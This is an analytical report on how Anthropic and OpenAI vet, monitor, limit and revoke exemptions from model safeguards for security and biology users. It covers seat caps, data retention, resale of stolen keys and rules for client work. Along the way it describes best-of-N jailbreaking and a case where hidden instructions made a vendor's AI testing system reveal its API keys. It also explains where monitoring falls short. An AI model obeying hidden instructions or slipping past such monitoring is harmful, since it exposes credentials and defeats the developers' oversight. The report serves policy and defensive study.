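The August announcement didn't specify what the US government contributed. Officials might have helped choose participants, supplied information about applicants or only advised on the rules. Their role matters most for foreign applicants, because an intelligence agency may know about links to a weapons program that a company can't find in public records.

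Anthropic sometimes verifies scientists without exempting them from its safeguards. In August it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to research groups and verified that each applicant led a group at an academic or nonprofit institution. Biologists who passed this check still couldn't use the Fable models for their professional work, because Anthropic required more than proof that they led a research group before it relaxed its safeguards.

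Anthropic also reviews individual projects in AI for Science, its wider grant program. Under the rules of 25 August, Anthropic gives each application a biosecurity assessment to check that the work wouldn't speed up something harmful. The assessment decides who receives credits, which don't by themselves relax a classifier. But a similar assessment could support an exemption, because it covers the proposed research as well as the people and the institution.

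### Why a real scientist can still be a risk

In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that the company had blocked them. One case was the proposal described earlier to modify the chikungunya virus.

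These cases show why credentials are weak evidence of intent in biology, though they don't show that anyone was building a weapon or that a trusted-access program failed. A scientist at a real institution could pass an identity check, prove an affiliation and describe research that fits the institution's mission. If the institution supports the dangerous work, its misconduct channel and named overseer won't help either, because the scientist isn't breaking its rules.

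In *Anthropic report*, a commentary on the five cases, Gounder (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that the law offered no protection against such use. She also found gaps in the screening of DNA orders and in federal rules for risky research. If those outside controls are weak, they are less likely to stop misuse when a developer approves the wrong institution.

### Comparison with existing biosafety checks

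Biologists already go through several kinds of vetting before they can do risky work, including review of their experiments by biosafety committees. In the United States, institutions that receive federal health-research money for work with engineered genetic material have long needed a committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. The committee looks at what the researchers want to make, how they will contain it and whether they have the right training. It reviews the experiments themselves, whereas OpenAI asks about the purpose of the research.

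The US select-agent program controls who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus. A laboratory must register with the government, accept inspections and appoint a responsible official. The FBI also checks each person who will have access, looking for legal bars such as a felony conviction. The overseer named under OpenAI's program resembles the responsible official, but is accountable to the institution and bound by a contract with the company. OpenAI's published requirements include neither inspections nor a government check on each user.

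DNA-synthesis firms are the closest comparison, since they are also private companies selling a general service to many customers. Firms that follow the industry's voluntary screening protocol check each customer and compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If an order looks dangerous, the firm asks the customer for more evidence of a legitimate use before shipping it.

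Under this approach, more hazardous orders get more vetting. An AI developer usually vets a customer once and then relaxes safeguards for a whole category of requests. It could instead follow the DNA firms and ask for a project description or a committee's approval when a user first requests help with something like making a virus more transmissible. This would slow some researchers down, but it would not affect most requests and would give the developer evidence about the riskiest work.

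A developer could also ask for existing biosafety documents. A select-agent registration would be strong evidence because the government issues it and checks the people it covers. A biosafety committee's approval would show that someone outside the research team had examined the experiment. But most biologists never need select-agent registration, which covers only listed agents. Committees mainly review physical work with biological material, so a biologist who designs proteins on a computer may have no approval to show.

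People can also consult AI systems much earlier than these other checks apply. A DNA firm receives an order after the design is finished, and an inspector visits a laboratory that already exists. A model may help someone choose what to design, before any committee has a protocol to review. Developers therefore can't leave all the vetting to biosafety officials, even where those officials do it well.

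### Proposals for tiered access to biological models

Researchers discussed tiered access to biological AI before these programs existed. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that language models could help people with little training, while biological design tools (specialised models that predict or design things such as proteins) would mainly extend what skilled people could do. He recommended that developers consider giving users different levels of access, and weigh this against the benefits of open release.

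Sandbrink's distinction matters for vetting because admitting only trained scientists can reduce the risk of a model giving novices step-by-step help, but not the risk of it making experts more dangerous. GPT-Rosalind raises both concerns, because it is a language model that can also coordinate specialist biological models and databases. OpenAI's emphasis on governance and insider controls makes sense for such a model, though most of those controls are promises.

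*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange et al., 2023) proposes access management among other measures, but notes that design tools take less computing power to train than large language models and that their makers often release them openly. Once a model is available to download, its users can't be vetted. A malicious expert whom OpenAI rejects could still use open design tools, though without a strong language model to run them.

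Another proposal, reported by Axios, came from an international group of more than 100 scientists, who called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI systems. If developers couldn't easily get data on what makes a virus more dangerous, for example, their open models would be less able to help people make viruses more dangerous. The controls would affect open models, which trusted-access programs can't, but not models already in circulation. Scientists would also need some form of vetting to use the restricted data.

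OpenAI's Discovery and Research tiers put part of the idea into practice by requiring a stricter review for stronger models, much as laboratories use higher levels of containment for more dangerous pathogens. But biosafety levels have published standards that a laboratory can prepare for, while OpenAI's November instructions don't explain what separates a Research applicant from a Discovery one.

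### Independent scientists, small laboratories and other countries

An independent biologist can't easily meet OpenAI's conditions. Trusted Access for Biology Research covers institutionally authorised work by organisations, and GPT-Rosalind is open only to organisations and university laboratories. Someone who analyses public genome data at home has no institution to authorise the work, even if it is harmless. Anthropic's AI for Science rules let individuals aged 18 or over apply, but a grant doesn't guarantee an exemption. For Mythos, Anthropic's November announcement refers to organisations.

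Developers have some reason to treat independent biologists more cautiously than independent bug hunters. An institution can notice odd behaviour, discipline staff and answer questions after an incident, and the harm from a biological accident can spread far beyond the person who caused it. But this argument is too broad to apply to the whole profession, because much of biology involves no dangerous organism. A project review like the one in Anthropic's grant program could identify low-risk work without requiring applicants to have an employer.

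Small companies can apply but may struggle to meet the conditions. In a three-person biotechnology start-up, colleagues could easily guess who made an anonymous complaint, and the person who oversees access may also be its main user. OpenAI lists insider controls as examples and asks for background checks only "where appropriate", so a reviewer could accept simpler arrangements, but the start-up can't be sure of that when it applies. A large university can produce the right policies immediately, although it has far more people who might misuse an account and its managers know each of them less well.

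Eligibility also depends on location. The Rosalind Academic Plan is only for US universities, so a laboratory in Nairobi or Zurich needs an Enterprise or Business agreement to request GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic's AI for Science rules exclude legal residents of several countries and territories, including China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, Syria and Myanmar. This restriction depends on residence, so a Canadian who lives in Beijing is ineligible. A Chinese virologist who lives in Boston may be eligible, though other parts of the rules, such as compliance with US export controls, could still exclude them.

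These rules keep out some people who work for hostile governments, but also scientists who study local outbreaks. A laboratory near a new outbreak may need help sooner than anyone else, yet it is less likely to have a contract with an American AI company.

### Chemists

None of these programs vets chemists separately, so a chemist at a drug company has to apply as part of a life-science organisation. OpenAI lists medicinal chemistry among GPT-Rosalind's uses but says the model is best suited to computational biologists, bioinformaticians and biologists in early drug discovery.

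A program for chemists would need different evidence, because biosafety committees don't normally review chemical synthesis. Applicants could submit licences to handle controlled substances, or records their laboratory keeps under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires governments to declare certain work with listed chemicals.

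## Limits, monitoring, expiry and revocation

When Anthropic or OpenAI approves an organisation, the ordinary safeguards should still apply to most of its employees. The organisation's administrators choose which people and projects get the exemption, and the developer monitors how they use it. Neither developer publishes an end date for its approvals, so an exemption can last until the developer withdraws it.

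### From an organisation to its people and projects

An approval often covers only part of a company. In its approval email of 2 September 2026, Anthropic limited the exemption to one organisation ID and to the uses the customer had described. A company with several Anthropic organisations has to apply for each one, and Anthropic counts a company's Claude account and its Console (API) account as separate organisations.

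Administrators then narrow the approval further, except on the simplest plans. Under the rules at the start of December 2026, the exemption applied to these users:

| Account | Who gets the exemption |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Pro, Max or Ultra | The verified individual |
| Anthropic Team | Every user |
| Anthropic Enterprise | People with a custom role that the administrator selects |
| Anthropic API | Members of a selected workspace, which can't be the default one |
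| OpenAI workspace for ChatGPT and Codex | People with a selected role |
| OpenAI API | People and software with a key from a selected project, which can't be the default one |

A company on Anthropic's Team plan can't limit the exemption to its security staff. This is less of a problem because Team customers can get only Defense Access. Anthropic advises companies with more than one tier to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account, so that a malware analyst doesn't get help with exploit development just because a colleague needs it.

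OpenAI manages workspace roles and API projects separately, so when a tester leaves the red team, an administrator has to remove their access in both. OpenAI also tells workspace owners to review both direct and group roles, since someone whose direct role is removed may still have the same role through a group.

An API project is a looser boundary than a role, because anyone with the project's key can send requests. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so someone who stole a key would also need access to the customer's network.

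### Anthropic's caps on users

Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of Defense users in an organisation, but caps Red Team Access at 75 users and Specialized Access at 25. Administrators can add members of the approved team up to the cap without a new application. If an organisation on the API exceeds its cap, every workspace loses its exemption until the number of users is back within the cap.

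Anthropic doesn't explain why it suspends everyone instead of only the extra users, but the likely reason is that the cap applies to the whole organisation. If one workspace has 50 red-team users and another has 30, neither exceeds the cap of 75 by itself, and Anthropic has no obvious way to decide which five people should lose access. Suspending every workspace leaves that choice to the customer and gives its administrators a strong reason to track the total.

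A company can also trigger the rule by accident, because every administrator of the organisation uses a seat. Anthropic probably counts administrators because they could add themselves to an exempt workspace. A firm with 70 testers and five administrators is at the limit. If it makes its billing manager an administrator, all 70 testers lose the exemption, possibly in the middle of a test. With Specialized Access, a company with eight administrators can have only 17 testers. Read literally, "every workspace" includes those with Defense Access, so a mistake about red-team seats could interrupt people who are responding to an attack. The Console shows how many seats are in use, so a careful administrator can avoid this.

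OpenAI's published rules for Daybreak don't include a similar cap. *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, a Lithuanian version of OpenAI's enterprise application form, restricts access to staff with a "valid need". OpenAI approves an organisation ID, API keys and specific user IDs, and makes the customer responsible for everything done with them. OpenAI can therefore monitor a known set of accounts, but the customer has more say over the size of the team.

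### Why monitoring needs stored conversations

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can't detect some kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. Any one version may look like an odd but harmless question. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a similar problem with requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack.

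Patterns of activity are especially important when monitoring exempt users, because a penetration tester's individual requests look like attacks even when the work is legitimate. A reviewer learns more from seeing that an account has worked on one client's servers for two weeks, or that it has suddenly started testing dozens of unrelated targets.

Anthropic requires data retention by default for everyone in the Cyber Verification Program. Its general 30-day retention rule applies only to the Fable and Mythos model families, which are listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Automated systems scan the stored conversations and flag possible misuse. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read the flagged material, and Anthropic records each access in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep something longer.

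People need to check the flags because most of them will probably be false alarms. In the earlier example, 8,982 legitimate users and 4 malicious ones received exemptions. Suppose an automated system flags three of the four malicious users and only 1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag about 93 accounts, about 90 of them belonging to legitimate users. If the developer suspended all 93 without review, it would be wrong about 97% of the time.

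Without stored conversations, a developer can't do this kind of checking, run old traffic through a better classifier, or find out what a thief obtained with a stolen key. Suppose a customer discovers that someone stole its key two weeks ago. The developer needs the logs to separate the thief's requests from the customer's and see whether the thief got a working exploit. Otherwise, it may have only account records and any classifier warnings from the time. A 30-day limit causes the same problem if the customer takes six weeks to notice the theft, because Anthropic will already have deleted the earliest unflagged conversations.

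### Customers who refuse retention

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an outside company store their data. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for its cyber program, listed organisations with zero data retention as ineligible. By October, Anthropic let organisations use the program without data retention if they had a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models and were working on their own systems.

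Both companies have since looked for ways to monitor these customers without holding their data. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's 30-day rule. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

Private Safety Processing keeps conversations on systems the customer controls, and OpenAI's software looks for patterns across them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives only the category and severity of an alert. Its staff can't read the conversations even after the software flags them, but the customer gets the full alert and can investigate. By late November, OpenAI generally required this system for API projects that used GPT-6 Cyber with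 zero data retention.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes much the same division of work. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, while automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins. Flags go directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't have to review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn, and it was not yet generally available in early December.

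The arrangements differ mainly in who can read a flagged conversation:

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who can read flagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard 30-day retention | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with every privacy option on | Customer's cloud account | Customer |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage | Customer |
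| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Customer; OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |

OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a specific customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises to tell the customer in writing beforehand. This is fair to honest companies, but it also gives a customer who is misusing the model time to stop before OpenAI starts keeping records.

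Leaving review to the customer should work well against a rogue employee or a thief, since the customer wants to catch them too. It works badly when the customer itself is responsible. A front company, for example, would receive the alerts about its own misuse and could ignore them. OpenAI would at least see the alerts' category and severity, and could suspend the account in response. Anthropic's announcement describes what the customer receives but not what Anthropic itself sees when all the privacy options are on. Vetting the organisation properly matters more when the developer can see less of what it does.

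### Whether approvals expire

Anthropic's cyber program page, its September approval email and OpenAI's Daybreak pages give no end date and don't mention periodic renewal. OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Biology Research refer to an "access period" but don't define its length. An individual contract could still set an end date, but the published rules describe open-ended approvals.

Other things do expire, and customers can easily mistake them for the approval:

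| What ends | Example | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|---|
| An API key | Until 15 December 2026, keys used with Anthropic's Defense Access have to expire within seven days | None; the customer needs a new key |
| A model | OpenAI removes GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 | The customer has to move to another model it has approval for |
| A retention arrangement | Anthropic's temporary offer of zero data retention on Fable models | None on the model's safeguards; the customer has to accept another form of monitoring |

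From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access, so software will need another way to log in. Short-lived keys limit how long a stolen key works, but replacing a key or moving to a new model doesn't involve checking whether the customer still does security work. A government can also order a model's withdrawal, regardless of any one customer's approval.

Developers sometimes change the conditions for existing users, which works a little like a renewal. OpenAI told individuals who already had Daybreak that they would lose it unless they met new account-security requirements by 1 October 2026. This would remove people who had not secured their accounts, but not someone who had left the profession since being approved.

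Open-ended approvals can become outdated. A testing firm might be sold, or a university might close the laboratory whose work justified its exemption. OpenAI requires customers to report any material change to their application, but a new owner with bad intentions is unlikely to report the sale.

An annual renewal would catch some of these cases. The main argument against it is the added work, since Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access were already taking longer than two weeks in early December. A short renewal would take less work. The customer could confirm its owners, users and the purpose of its work, and the developer could repeat the full review only if something had changed.

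### Grounds for suspension and duties to report

Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies or, according to its approval email, falls outside the approved uses. Narrowing is useful when a customer has misunderstood the rules, because Anthropic can remove only the part of the exemption that caused trouble. An organisation can also lose access for using the exemption to serve clients without permission.

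OpenAI's terms for cyber and biology are broader. They let OpenAI take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business, including ending access, without having to show that the customer broke a rule. OpenAI can also add new conditions, so it can respond to a vague suspicion without cutting the customer off. A customer who gives false information, or who fails to report a change to the information in its application, is in material breach of contract.

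OpenAI may revoke an individual Daybreak user's approval if they turn off the required account security, no longer have a suitable hardware key or change to a plan that doesn't qualify. Each of these changes makes the account easier to steal or takes it outside the program's rules, though none is evidence of misuse.

Customers also have to report problems themselves. Under the biology terms, an institution must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, any misuse, or any violation of the terms. Under the cyber terms, OpenAI asks customers to notify it "immediately" if they know of or reasonably suspect unauthorised use, including use by staff for a purpose OpenAI hasn't approved.

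A 24-hour limit probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, where misuse can happen much faster. But the rule works only if the institution notices the misuse, which is mainly the job of its named overseer.

OpenAI's program terms don't promise the customer a warning before a suspension. This makes sense if someone has stolen the account, because the warning might go to the thief. It is harder to justify when the only problem is a change of plan or a missing document.

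### Reapplying and appealing

A customer who loses an exemption has few published ways to contest the decision. Anthropic has a form for reporting that its classifiers wrongly blocked a request, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, according to its program page. The page doesn't describe an appeal against withdrawal or specify whether the seven-day rule also applies to customers who have lost access.

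To regain access, individuals who lose Daybreak over account security have to fix the problem and then verify their identity again, and OpenAI may reject the new application. For other kinds of revocation, OpenAI tells users to follow the instructions in the notice they receive, so it may allow some appeals that its help page doesn't describe.

Customers who use Private Safety Processing can appeal by showing OpenAI the relevant conversations. They chose the system to keep those conversations private, so a bank, for example, might have to choose between disclosing confidential material and losing its access. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, lists appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

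### OpenAI's verification error

On 19 August 2026, people who had passed OpenAI's identity check began to report that Daybreak Blue had disappeared from their accounts. One user in the OpenAI community forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* had been approved eight days earlier, and another had used the program for more than a month. Several said they had received no warning. The cyber page showed them the option to start verification, as if they had never applied.

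OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would need to verify again. It emailed them instructions, but these didn't work for some users. One reported that after three rejections, the page no longer let them start the process. Another said support staff had confirmed the technical issue but couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

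These accounts come from people who had trouble and posted about it, so we can't tell how many users were affected or how many got their access back. Some of the later rejections may have been correct, if the fault had given access to unverified people.

Legitimate users affected by the fault immediately went back to standard safeguards. Someone analysing malware could have started getting refusals halfway through the job, without knowing when the refusals would stop. OpenAI also reviewed the new applications under its current requirements, so a person who had done nothing wrong could lose access by not meeting a requirement that didn't exist when they first applied. Users the fault hadn't affected didn't need to verify again because of it.

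Revoking an exemption by mistake can also make misuse more likely. Anthropic argued in 2025 that exemptions give scientists less reason to look for jailbreaks, and the same should be true of security workers. A security worker whose exemption is mistakenly revoked has more reason to look for jailbreaks, and may switch to a model that nobody monitors.

OpenAI could have reduced these costs by letting affected users keep Blue for a few weeks while they verified again, at least where it saw no signs of misuse. That would have been reasonable if the fault had only lost the records of valid approvals. But if the fault had let in people who never passed the check, a grace period would have let them keep an exemption they shouldn't have had. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to show which happened. Either way, it could have had a person review rejections of previously approved users.

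### What revocation can't undo

Revoking an exemption affects only future requests. A tester who has already received a working exploit can still use it, and a biologist who has learned how to solve a difficult laboratory problem still knows the solution. OpenAI says that losing Trusted Access doesn't delete a user's ChatGPT account or existing chats, so the original answers may also remain available.

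The developer can sometimes make what the user obtained less useful. If its records show that a suspended user got an exploit for an unknown flaw, it can tell the software's maker, and the exploit will stop working on machines whose owners install the patch. The developer needs to know which flaw was involved, so if an alert contains only a category and a severity, it would have to ask the customer. Biology usually has no such quick remedy.

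A suspended user can still use the public models and may also apply to another developer for an exemption. The programs' published rules don't mention companies sharing revocation records, so that developer's reviewer might not learn why the applicant lost access.

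## Account sharing, resale and work for clients

Someone whom a developer has rejected or suspended can still try to use another person's exemption. An approved user might lend a colleague a login, sell access to strangers, or leave an API key in public code, where someone could steal it. A company might also connect its exempt account to a product that passes on requests from people the developer has never checked.

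A customer whose key leaks will usually help to stop the thief, while one who sells access will try to hide it. A customer may also connect a product to its exempt account by mistake. For example, an engineer at a security firm might reuse the exempt project's key for the help chatbot on the firm's website. The relaxed safeguards would then apply to any visitor who asks the chatbot for an exploit.

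### Evidence of theft and resale

Criminals already steal and trade access to ordinary AI accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking hacktivist wrote a program that searched public software packages for exposed keys and tested which ones worked. The hacktivist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties and media organisations for a month, and switched between the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' requests. In another case, affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

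Some resellers also cheat their customers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. A security worker who bought cheap access from such a group could have the login to their exempt account stolen.

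According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Moonshot spread the requests across 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, so a limit on each account's volume would probably have missed most of them. A reseller with one exempt account couldn't spread out its traffic this way, so the resale should be easier to notice.

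The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has linked resellers to an increase since September in attacks by AI agents. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) advises organisations on defending against these attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combined widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Martin gives no figures for how many attackers used resellers, and the quoted passage doesn't mention trusted-access accounts.

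As of early December 2026, no public case clearly involves the sharing, theft or resale of a vetted customer's exemption. The closest may be a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic confirmed it was investigating, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO warns cybersecurity naivety must end* (2026).

Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one case in which someone copied a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic's cyber exemptions also covered Opus models from April, and criminals in the reported cases used Opus. Anthropic doesn't identify any of those accounts as exempt.

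Anthropic reports that criminal groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs. One Russian-speaking actor hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would read, and the system revealed its API keys. The actor then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it.

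### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI also forbids its ordinary customers to share logins or to resell or lease access, in a customer agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's June help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, applied a similar ban to vetted customers.

The fullest terms for vetted customers date from August and appear in OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, an Albanian copy of the enterprise application form with its legal terms in English. Customers may not make their approved credentials available to third parties. They also may not share or sell access to the capabilities those credentials unlock unless OpenAI agrees in writing beforehand. The second ban covers a firm that keeps its credentials secret but lets outsiders send requests through its website.

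As under the biology terms, the customer also has to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the rules. The standard agreement's limits on liability don't apply. Because OpenAI holds the customer responsible for everything done with the customer's credentials, the customer might have to pay even if someone stole the key and misused it. One leaked key could ruin a three-person testing firm, so some small defenders may decide not to apply.

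OpenAI's government program has narrower terms. Contractors and security vendors may use it only to support the approved government work, so a contractor that tests a ministry's network can't use the same access for its commercial customers.

In late November, OpenAI still banned "resale, proxying, embedding, or downstream access" for customers and other outsiders. Its help pages for Daybreak don't include the liability clause, which may have changed since August.

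### Controls on logins and keys

Contract terms won't deter a thief, so both companies also try to make stolen or borrowed credentials less useful. Each control works against some kinds of outside access but not others:

| Control | Shared login | Leaked API key | Paid resale | Product that passes on requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | Makes sharing at a distance hard | No effect | Makes a login hard to sell | No effect |
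| Short-lived credentials | Little effect | Limit how long the thief has access | Force the seller to keep supplying new ones | No effect |
| Network allowlist | Blocks use from other networks | Blocks use from other networks | Blocks direct use by the buyer | No effect if the product runs on an approved network |
| Managed devices | Discourage use on private computers | Reduce theft by malware | Help an employer catch a dishonest employee | Little effect |

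OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have at least one hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in by using a secret stored inside it. It gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to get one. The secret must be impossible to copy. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, probably because the user could copy it to someone else's device. OpenAI checks the key's model when the user registers it.

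Individual users have to turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security as well, which disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. A user could still lend someone the hardware key or log in on that person's computer, but selling the login to a stranger abroad becomes much harder. OpenAI instead requires organisations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red, so staff log in through their employer's system. When someone leaves, the employer can end their access by closing one account.

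Hardware keys also protect against fake login pages. The Russian-speaking actor described above ran lookalike identity-verification sites that passed the victim's details to the real service and captured the logged-in session. A hardware key won't complete a login for the wrong web address. Anthropic already requires this kind of phishing-resistant login for the higher tiers and will require it for Defense Access from 15 December 2026.

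Software can't press a button on a hardware key, so it usually logs in with an API key. If Anthropic's current seven-day rule for Defense Access had applied to the key that the ShinyHunters affiliates stole, the key would have worked for at most one week instead of about three weeks.

Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on 15 December. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's software proves its identity through the customer's own cloud or login system and receives a temporary credential. The customer then has no permanent key to accidentally leave in public code. Console workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access must already keep API keys turned off.

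Temporary credentials don't help much if the thief controls the computer that receives them. In one scheme that Anthropic describes, malware disguised as AI software kept collecting new login sessions after victims had reset their old ones. Anthropic therefore also requires customers with Red Team Access to use devices their organisation controls, and those with Specialized Access to use managed devices with malware protection. The employer can update these devices and limit what staff install.

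OpenAI's network allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber covers requests coming in to the model, while Anthropic's network rule for its higher tiers covers traffic leaving the customer's computers. Anthropic's rule could stop malware from sending a stolen credential to a criminal's server. Neither would necessarily stop an intruder who sends requests to the model from inside the customer's network.

Anthropic checks some of these conditions itself, and a Console workspace stays inactive until it meets them. The organisation attests that it meets the others, such as control of devices and outbound traffic.

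### Anthropic's rules for client work

Technical controls do little about a product that passes on requests, because the product uses a valid credential from an approved computer. Anthropic deals with these products by approving each one separately. Membership of its Cyber Verification Program covers only "internal use", meaning work on the organisation's own code, products and systems, plus independent bug-bounty research. An organisation needs a further approval for each security service or product it offers to customers. These were Anthropic's rules in early December 2026:

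| Offering | What customers can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed; they never prompt the model or see its raw output | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool, but not direct the model or see its raw output | Open to applications for Defense Access only; data retention required |
| Unconstrained product | Prompt the model, or use it in any other way the first two categories exclude | No applications yet |

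In a managed service, a vetted tester decides what to ask and checks the answer before it reaches the client. A constrained product may have no person between the client and the model, so its safety depends on how well the firm designed it. This is probably why Anthropic allows such products only for defensive work and insists on keeping the data.

A firm may struggle to guarantee that customers can't direct the model. A tool that scans customers' files has to let the model read them, and a malicious customer could hide instructions in a file. The attack on the AI vendor's testing system worked much the same way. Anthropic's published list of what applicants should prepare includes how customers interact with the product, but not a test against hidden instructions.

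Anthropic offers one way to use an exemption inside another company's product. Users of some third-party platforms that run on Claude can apply for their own Defense or Red Team Access and link it to the platform, which then passes on requests from people Anthropic has vetted.

A firm applying to offer a managed service explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who approves the application. Anthropic aims to answer within about a week. Anthropic doesn't list a check on the firm's customers, so the firm has to make sure that a client who orders an attack on a website owns the site.

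### OpenAI's partner program

OpenAI's Daybreak rules allow users to test other people's systems with permission, but OpenAI does not count "externally offered security services" as internal use. A testing firm may therefore break OpenAI's rules by using Daybreak for a client's job, even with the client's full permission.

In June, OpenAI opened a partner program that let members build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their security products and services, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reported that by August, partners could also use the models in their work for clients. In both cases, only the partner had direct access to the model.

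OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* now describes two options that resemble Anthropic's. Partners can put approved capabilities into products with limited workflows and "curated outputs", or sell managed services in which their own trained staff operate the model. OpenAI's product option may be broader than Anthropic's, because Cisco is trying out Red as well as Blue in its scanners.

Firms submit a form, and OpenAI contacts them if it thinks their work is a good fit. It doesn't publish requirements like Anthropic's, and the partners it names include large security companies such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, so a small testing firm can't easily judge its chances.

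### A testing firm with ten clients

Suppose a security firm has Red Team Access through Anthropic's API. At first, it can use this exemption only on its own systems. It applies for approval of its penetration-testing service and, while it waits, does client work in a separate workspace with standard safeguards.

Anthropic approves each service, so one approval should cover all ten clients. The clients don't count towards the cap of 75 users because they never use the model. The firm could take on 50 more clients without Anthropic vetting anyone else.

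Seven of the clients want only a report on their weaknesses, which fits the rules as long as the firm's staff review it. The other three ask for more:

- A bank refuses to let Anthropic store any data about its network. Anthropic allows exempt work without data retention only for internal use, so the firm would have to test the bank without the exemption.
- A retailer wants a chat window where its engineers can question the model about the results. That would be an unconstrained product, which Anthropic doesn't yet approve. The engineers can send their questions to a tester, who asks the model and reviews the answers.
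- A manufacturer wants logins for its own red team. The firm can't provide them, but the manufacturer can apply for Red Team Access itself.

The manufacturer couldn't solve the problem by getting approved itself and lending its account to the firm. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

Later, the firm builds a scanner that checks the clients' systems every week and shows them a fixed list of confirmed flaws. The scanner is a different offering, so it needs its own approval as a constrained product. It can use Defense Access to validate vulnerabilities, but it can't use the firm's Red Team Access to develop exploits. If the firm launches it without approval, Anthropic can remove the firm from the program, and all the clients would lose the benefit of the exemption.

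If the firm used Daybreak Red instead, it couldn't use its exemption for any of the ten clients until it joined OpenAI's partner program. The retailer's chat window would probably be a problem there too, because OpenAI wants partners to offer limited workflows and not share their direct access to the model.

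## Keeping and sharing hazardous outputs

Users still have everything the model wrote for them after their exemption is revoked, so the risk also depends on where they store it and whom they share it with. A penetration tester may have saved a working exploit on a laptop, in the firm's ticketing system and in a backup. A malware analyst's notes may explain the malware well enough for someone to rebuild it. A biologist can email a laboratory protocol or a file of protein designs to a colleague, who can use it without an account with the developer.

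### What the program terms require of users

Anthropic and OpenAI regulate access in detail but have published few duties on outputs. The table covers Anthropic's cyber rules in early December 2026, OpenAI's cyber terms of August and its biology terms of September:

| Duty | Anthropic, cyber | OpenAI, cyber | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing outputs securely | No specific rule; higher tiers require devices the organisation controls | No specific rule | No specific rule; general controls against insiders |
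| Deleting outputs | None | None | None |
| Publishing outputs | Allows independent coordinated disclosure "within the program's rules" | Doesn't prohibit responsible disclosure, if it doesn't enable real-world harm | None |
| Passing outputs to others | Clients of an approved service never see raw output | Bans sharing access to the capabilities, but has no specific rule on outputs | None |

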